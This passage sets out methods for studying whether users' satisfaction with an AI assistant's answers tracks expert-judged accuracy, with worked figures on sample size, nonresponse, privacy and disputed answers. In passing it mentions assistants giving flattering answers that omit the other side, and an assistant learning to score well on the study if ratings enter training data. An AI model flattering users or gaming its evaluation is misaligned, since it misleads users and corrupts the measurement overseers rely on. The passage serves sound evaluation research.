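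A second assistant could have the same accuracy but users who are satisfied with 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A satisfied rating would then multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5, raising the chance to 91%. Overall satisfaction would be only 69%, because fewer people are satisfied with wrong answers. The second assistant would rank below the first on satisfaction, by eight points, although its users are much less likely to be misled.

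#### How many answers the study needs

The margin of error for misplaced satisfaction depends on the number of wrong answers. With 150 of them, the 70% has a margin of about 7 points. The 10-point gap between the 80% and the 70% has a margin of about 8 points, so it is barely enough to show that satisfaction depends on accuracy. If the assistant were 91% accurate, 500 answers would include only 45 wrong ones, and the margin for misplaced satisfaction would grow to 13 points. The company would then need about 1,700 answers to get 150 wrong ones.

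Mistakes by the experts also make users look like worse judges of accuracy than they are. If the experts accidentally mismarked 10% of answers, satisfaction would appear to be about 80% for correct answers and 72% for wrong ones, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7.5.

The rate of misplaced satisfaction can rise while users are better off, because developers will probably first fix the errors that users complain about. Suppose a new version reduces the errors in 500 answers from 150 to 50, and 45 of those 50 satisfy the user. The rate has risen from 70% to 90%, but the number of wrong answers that satisfy the user has fallen from 105 to 45. A company should publish the whole table, because either figure alone could mislead.

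### Users who don't respond, and users who want privacy

To get 500 ratings, the company might have to invite the users behind 2,000 conversations. Suppose daily users had 1,200 of these conversations and occasional users had 800. Daily users rate 400 answers and are satisfied with 330 (82.5%), while occasional users rate 100 and are satisfied with 55 (55%). Occasional users therefore account for 40% of the conversations but only 20% of the ratings. Weighting each group by its share of conversations gives a satisfaction rate of 0.6 × 82.5% + 0.4 × 55%, or about 72%, instead of the unweighted 77%. The company should apply the same weights to every cell of the table.

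Weighting by usage can't correct for everything, because users annoyed by an answer may ignore the invitation however often they use the assistant. To check, the company could choose 200 of the 1,500 silent cases at random and offer a larger payment for responding. If 150 of these people respond and only 60% are satisfied, the best estimate for everybody is 0.25 × 77% + 0.75 × 60%, or about 64%. Treating the 150 as typical of the silent users is still a guess, but a much better one than assuming that silent users are like the people who responded at once.

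Experts have to read an answer to judge its accuracy, and many people would object to a stranger reading their conversations. The survey invitation should therefore ask for permission as well as a rating. People will refuse most often when the conversation is about illness, debt or a failing marriage, so the study will tend to lose the topics on which errors do the most harm.

Software can cover part of this gap. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that labels conversations and summarises them in groups, so that researchers don't need to read each one. A company could have a model grade the answers that users don't want to share, then check the model by comparing its grades with the experts' on the answers that users did share. This check would be less informative about private subjects, where the model may make different mistakes.

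The experts don't need users' names, so the company can remove identifying details before they start, but it should keep a code that links each answer to its user. If an expert finds that an answer gave someone a dose five times too high, someone has an ethical duty to warn the user once the user has given the rating. The company should also keep these ratings out of its training data, or the assistant will be trained to score well on the study.

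### Later consequences and disputed answers

Even a well-run study asks for the user's opinion before most consequences of an answer appear, such as Marta's letter from the tax office. Sharma and colleagues could detect harm only when users mentioned it in the same conversation, so they regard their figures as a lower limit. A second rating after six months would reveal some regrets, but only from users who had discovered the error and remembered where it came from. Experts can estimate the harm each wrong answer could cause, so that the company can report how many of the 105 wrong answers that satisfied users were trivial, such as a museum's opening year, and how many could harm someone's finances or health.

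Disputed questions are harder to handle because the table needs every answer marked correct or wrong. Suppose that of 150 answers marked wrong, the experts agree that 100 are wrong but are split over the other 50, and that users were satisfied with 60 of the 100 and 45 of the 50. Misplaced satisfaction is 70% if the disputed answers count as wrong and 60% if the company leaves them out. A separate row for disputed answers would let readers work out both percentages.

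Experts might disagree about nearly every answer to a question such as whether to forgive a friend. They may still agree on whether the assistant gave the other person's side of the story, which Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers were less likely to do. The experts can mark whether each answer did this, and the company can check whether users were more or less satisfied when it didn't.
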